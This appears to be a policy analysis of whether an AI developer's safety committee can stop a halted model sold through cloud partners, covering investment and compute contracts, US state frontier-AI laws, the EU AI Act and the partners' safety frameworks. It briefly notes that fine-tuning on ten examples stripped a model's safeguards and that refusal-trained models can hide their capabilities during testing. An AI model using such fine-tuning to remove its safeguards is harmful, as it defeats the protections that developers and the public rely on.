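Anthropic depends on cloud companies too, though no single one has had the position Microsoft has had with OpenAI. In January 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) published a staff report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It found that the cloud companies' investments gave them shares in the developers, part of their revenue, and certain "consultation, control, and exclusivity rights". Squire Patton Boggs' *FTC report on AI sector illuminates future enforcement* notes that the developers also had to spend large sums on their partners' cloud services.

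The report's concern was competition, and its legal effect has been limited. Ferguson disagreed with some of it in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), days before he became the agency's chairman. In August 2025, Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) still described the report's significance as uncertain. But the finding on control rights gives a safety committee reason to read every investment agreement as well as the license, because a right to be consulted about a major decision could delay a halt even if it couldn't prevent one.

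The three partnerships in the FTC's study involved more than $20 billion of investment in total, according to the FTC. By June 2026, Amazon alone had invested $18 billion in Anthropic, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). But Anthropic disclosed in its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing that its strategic partners mainly hold shares that carry no vote except where the law requires one. Anthropic's agreements cap Amazon's ownership at 12% and Google's at 14.99%, although each investor can waive its own cap, according to Zinner's *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (2026).

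The computing contracts give the cloud companies much more leverage. As of its amended IPO filing, Anthropic had committed to pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*). Anthropic must pay for the capacity the cloud companies deliver, even if it doesn't use it. A halt that cut Anthropic's sales for three months wouldn't by itself reduce what it owes.

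Zinner writes that Anthropic can end any of the three agreements only if the supplier commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it. Anthropic therefore can't threaten to move its spending elsewhere when a cloud company is slow to withdraw a dangerous model, unless the same contract includes a duty to withdraw and breaking that duty would be a serious breach. A duty in a separate sales agreement might not help.

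A long halt could also reduce Anthropic's funding. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but it can defer money tied to revenue targets if Anthropic misses them. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, so a short halt of one model probably wouldn't make it miss them, though withdrawing its best-selling model for most of a year might.

Anthropic's IPO filing contains little about who can stop a model on another company's cloud. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, describes 33 exhibits, including heavily redacted financing agreements with AWS and Google. None of those he lists is a contract for selling Claude through a cloud. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Anthropic warned investors its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".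 Investors have good reason to ask whether Anthropic can make its largest distributors stop selling a model that turns out to pose such a risk.

According to the filing, as reported by Rijo (2026) in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*, Anthropic contracts directly with customers who buy through the clouds and pays each cloud company a fee. This makes a halt easier, because Anthropic can write its right to suspend into the customer's contract and spare the cloud company many of the complaints. But Anthropic also has a reason to hesitate, because a halt would put revenue from these sales at risk. Cloud marketplaces brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023, EconoTimes reports.

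Selling through three rival clouds gives Anthropic bargaining power that OpenAI lacked while it relied on Microsoft. If one cloud company refuses to accept a duty to suspend, Anthropic can withhold its next model there and offer it on the other two. The threat is strongest just before a launch that customers are waiting for, and weakens once the model is on sale everywhere. Even before such a launch, Anthropic may not hold out for long, as its retreat on data retention suggests.

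## Whether the partner's own duties can replace the veto

A partner like Microsoft has its own safety staff, policies and legal obligations. If these would stop it from releasing a dangerous model, the developer's committee has little need to veto the release. This argument holds only if the partner's duties apply to models built by another company and are strong enough to keep a dangerous one off the market.

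Suppose a developer trains a model using 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and licenses it to a cloud company, which receives the weights. The cloud company fine-tunes the model for software engineers, using another 4 × 10²⁴ operations (less than 1% of the original amount), and plans to sell the result in the United States and Europe. The developer's safety committee then halts the original model because tests show it can break into well-defended computer systems.

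### Licensing a model usually counts as deploying it

Three American states have passed laws about the most capable AI models. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, has applied since January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reached its final form in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). In July, Illinois's governor signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, or SB 315, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027, and borrow most of California's definitions.

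Under all three laws, to "deploy" a frontier model is to make it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The developer's model qualifies, and handing over its weights under a license to copy and modify them clearly counts as deployment, even if the public cannot use the model yet.

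The developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. If it and its affiliates earned more than $500 million the year before, the report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. This is roughly the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. On this reading, the report is due when the cloud company gets the weights, which may be months before that company launches a product. A safety committee could hold its own review then, since management needs to finish the risk assessment by that point anyway.

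A developer could object that requiring the report to include the model's "release date" suggests the legislators had a public launch in mind. The laws also exempt making a model available mainly for developing or evaluating it. A partner that receives the weights early to adapt them to its computers might fall under this exemption until it starts selling.

It is less clear whether a subsidiary counts as a third party. The laws define an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by, or is under common control with another. California and New York use the term only to add up revenue for the $500 million test, so being an affiliate doesn't give a company duties of its own. Microsoft probably isn't an affiliate of OpenAI, because neither company controls the other.

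### Duties that follow the training

Most of the duties in these laws fall on a "frontier developer", a person who has trained or started to train a frontier model. A licensee that only runs or sells someone else's model isn't one. Kilpatrick Townsend's *From Transparency to Oversight* similarly describes an earlier version of the New York law as not regulating deployers as a separate class.

Fine-tuning makes this a little less certain. In California and New York, a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to pass the 10²⁶ threshold. The cloud company used 4% of that. The threshold counts the original training run together with later fine-tuning, so a regulator could try to add the developer's computing to the cloud company's. That would be difficult because the laws require that "the person has used" the computing power.

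The Illinois General Assembly left those words out. Its definition covers anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", which makes the regulator's argument easier to make. Accepting that argument would still have a strange result, because a small firm that spent a few hundred dollars on fine-tuning could become a frontier developer.

Some partners are already frontier developers because they train their own models. Google, for example, trains Gemini and also sells Claude. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish a report before deploying "a new frontier model", and doesn't limit this requirement to models the developer trained. On a literal reading, Google would have to publish a report on each new Claude model before making it available. A court might well reject that reading, since the law's other main requirement, a published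 safety framework, applies only to the developer's own frontier models.

Another loosely worded passage in New York's law bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement, but penalizes "any person" who does so. If that included the cloud company, the company would have to file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, or pay $1,000 a day. The penalty more likely applies only to companies that were required to file.

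The developer also has to report critical safety incidents, such as a disaster its model contributed to. California's deadline is 15 days after the developer discovers an incident, and the deadline in New York and Illinois is 72 hours after it learns enough about one. This duty probably covers an attack that someone carries out with the cloud company's version. But the reporting period doesn't start until the developer finds out, and these laws don't require the cloud company, which sees the traffic, to tell the developer.

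New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, seems to have expected this problem. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes her memo on signing the original bill. It allowed a developer reporting an incident with a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" to describe the limits of its knowledge. The final law doesn't include that provision, but it preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

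### Providers and modifiers in the European Union

The EU's AI Act puts the main duties for a general-purpose model on its provider, the company that develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. A company places a model on the market when it first makes it available in the EU, which includes supplying it to another company for distribution or use. The developer in the example would therefore normally be the provider once it licensed the model for sale in Europe.

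The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. The provider of such a model must evaluate it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

A company that modifies someone else's model can become the provider of the modified version. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at one third of the computing used to train the original. One third of the original model's 5 × 10²⁶ operations is about 1.7 × 10²⁶, roughly 40 times what the cloud company used, so the cloud company isn't a provider under that test.

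The answer changes if the cloud company doesn't know how much computing the developer used and can't estimate it. For a model with systemic risk, the guidelines then set the threshold at one third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. The cloud company's 4 × 10²⁴ is above that, so the company would take on a provider's duties. A developer's secrecy could therefore leave its partner more heavily regulated, although a partner that holds the weights can usually make a decent estimate.

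The amount of computing used to modify a model is easy to measure, but it is a poor guide to how much the modification affects safety. Qi and colleagues removed a model's safeguards with ten training examples, which takes far less computing than either threshold. The guidelines don't bind courts, and the Commission has kept the option of revising the figures.

Another part of the guidelines is more useful to a safety committee. If a developer clearly excludes the EU market when it supplies a model, and another company builds the model into a product and sells it there anyway, that company counts as the model's provider under the guidelines. A developer could therefore exclude the EU from each model's license until its committee had cleared the model. A partner that launched there early would have to meet the provider's duties itself. It is doubtful whether the developer could add the exclusion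 after a halt, because it may already have placed the model on the market by then.

The cloud company may also be the provider of an AI *system*, the Act's term for a product built on a model. The strictest duties for systems depend mainly on what the system is used for, such as screening job applicants. They aren't designed for a coding assistant that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers.

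### Whether the law can stop a launch

The California and New York laws and Illinois's rules on deployment mainly require large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They don't give any official the power to halt a dangerous model. If a developer released a model above the level of risk it had promised not to exceed, California's attorney general could seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's maximum rises to $3 million after the first violation. These amounts are small for companies with billions of dollars in revenue.

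Illinois will also require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible for safety have real power. The audit could provide good evidence about whether a developer's veto works, but it doesn't cover a licensee that isn't a large frontier developer.

SB 53 provides even less protection for sales to the federal government. It excludes the government's lawful activity from its definition of catastrophic risk, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract.

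The EU comes closer to a public veto. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, including by requiring a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But in the example the provider is the developer. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, the developer would still need the cloud company's cooperation to remove the licensed copies. The cloud company would probably take the Commission more seriously than the developer's committee.

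Ordinary liability law applies to the cloud company whether or not it trained the model. If the company knew why the committee had halted the model but sold it anyway, and someone used it to attack a hospital, the company would struggle to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. This gives the developer a good reason to send its partners a written warning with every halt, even if they have no duty to obey. The threat of a lawsuit might deter a careful company, but people usually can't sue for damages until the harm has happened.

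### What the partners have promised

Microsoft, Amazon and Google have each published a framework for handling models with dangerous capabilities. Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework, from February 2025, covers frontier models that Amazon develops, so it applies to Amazon's Nova models but not to Claude on Bedrock. When a model crosses one of Amazon's thresholds, senior executives review the safeguards.

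Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also applies to Google's own models. Under the September 2025 version, a model that reaches certain capability levels needs a safety case (a written argument that its risks are acceptable), which an internal governance body must approve before general release. Google made no similar promise about Claude in the framework.

Microsoft's position is less clear. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* submission to the OECD connects its framework with "the development and deployment of highly capable AI models", which could include an OpenAI model that Microsoft deploys but does not necessarily do so. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves less capable models to the company's broader AI governance program.

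That broader program seems to cover other companies' models. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes stronger reviews before release and a revised internal standard for the models, platforms and applications that Microsoft develops and deploys. According to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026), the requirements now depend on whether Microsoft is building a system or deploying it. Microsoft could therefore check an OpenAI model less thoroughly, assuming that OpenAI has already tested it. That assumption would be reasonable for most models, but not for one that OpenAI's own committee had halted.

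The 2025 version of Microsoft's framework left the final decision on deployment to the executives in charge of AI governance or their delegates. It also committed Microsoft to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't adequately reduce. But none of the three frameworks, in their 2025 versions, gave a board committee a veto like the SSC's. Management could overrule its own safety staff, and a company can usually rewrite a voluntary framework whenever it likes.

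### OpenAI's frameworks and its licensees

The main rules in OpenAI's safety policies don't mention licensees. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every frontier model that "we plan to deploy externally". It also covers significant changes to how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as enabling fine-tuning or releasing the weights. Sending weights to Microsoft could fit either description, though OpenAI probably had its own launches and public weight releases in mind.

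If the framework does apply and a model reaches a dangerous level of capability, OpenAI's staff have to write a report on how the safeguards would work in that particular deployment. This would be useful on Azure, where Microsoft does the monitoring, because an honest report would have to cover Microsoft's filters as well as OpenAI's. Under the framework, OpenAI's leadership makes the decision, with oversight by the SSC.

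The framework could also let a partner's release weaken OpenAI's own safeguards. If another frontier developer releases a highly capable system without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its requirements in that area. It must conclude that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the other developer. Nothing in the exception excludes Microsoft, which trains its own models, although OpenAI wrote it with competitors in mind. If Microsoft released a model derived from OpenAI's with poor safeguards, OpenAI's management could cite that release as a reason to relax its own standards. The SSC could still refuse, because it can require more than the thresholds do.

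OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which shares its name with Microsoft's, applies mainly to models deployed externally. Since it serves as OpenAI's framework under SB 53, a model licensed to Microsoft should count as deployed. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risks are too high, and to consider the model's "release and distribution strategy" when it chooses safeguards. That wording would allow conditions on partners, but the framework sets none and never mentions Microsoft.

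The document also assigns responsibility in Europe to a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited. It is the provider of OpenAI's systemic-risk models there, and its board oversees those risks for EU purposes. The SSC sees material changes to the framework. If OpenAI Ireland's directors and the SSC disagreed about a model, OpenAI would presumably have to follow whichever was stricter, but the framework has no procedure for resolving the disagreement.

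When OpenAI (2026) announced the newer document in May, it described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. In August it promised to update the framework, which Not For Private Gain says it hadn't changed since April 2025, before the restructuring that confirmed the SSC's power to halt releases. The update would be a natural place to add a rule that OpenAI won't deliver a model to a licensee until the SSC has cleared it. OpenAI could adopt that rule without Microsoft's consent, though following it might breach an existing promise to deliver.

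### When a second review helps

Two reviews can let through far fewer dangerous models than one. Suppose the developer's committee catches 90% of dangerous models, the cloud company's reviewers catch 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If either can stop a model everywhere, only the 2% of dangerous models that both miss will get through.

But the cloud company's reviewers usually can't stop the developer's launch, and without a veto over the partner, the developer's committee can't stop the cloud company's launch. If both companies hold the weights and each decides only for itself, a dangerous model stays off the market only when both catch it. At least one company then releases it 28% of the time. If the developer's committee decided for both companies, only 10% of dangerous models would get through, even if the cloud company had no reviewers.

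The real numbers are unknown, and the developer's and partner's mistakes would be related. If the partner relies on the developer's test results, it will tend to miss what the developer missed. Without them, it may know too little. OpenAI's framework, for instance, calls for testing a version of a model that almost never refuses requests on safety grounds, which may mean making a special copy. A partner that tests only the ordinary version could think the model is unable to do something when it is only refusing. Microsoft could probably make a similar copy itself, but it would have to know what to look for.

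The partner's reviewers also work for executives who answer to its shareholders, but that doesn't make them careless. Microsoft could lose many of its business customers after a serious incident, and Amazon's researchers found the way around Fable 5's safeguards. A partner may also be better than the developer at finding faults in the partner's own products. Microsoft reviewed its products separately even when it shared a board with OpenAI.

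Shareholders would bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster such as an engineered pandemic. Under OpenAI's memorandum with California, the SSC must ignore shareholders' financial interests on safety questions. No partner's reviewers are known to work under a similar rule, and they would be deciding about a product their company was ready to sell. Their review is therefore a valuable addition to the veto but a poor replacement for it, especially when the SSC has already found a danger and the partner hasn't seen the evidence.

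A partner could close some of this gap by promising, in its own published framework, not to release any model that the developer's committee has halted. Because SB 53 penalizes a large frontier developer that fails to comply with its own framework, California's attorney general might then be able to enforce the promise, even if the license had no such term. This could work for Google, which almost certainly trains models above the threshold, but not for a cloud company that had never trained one. But the partner could argue that the law covers only promises about its own models.
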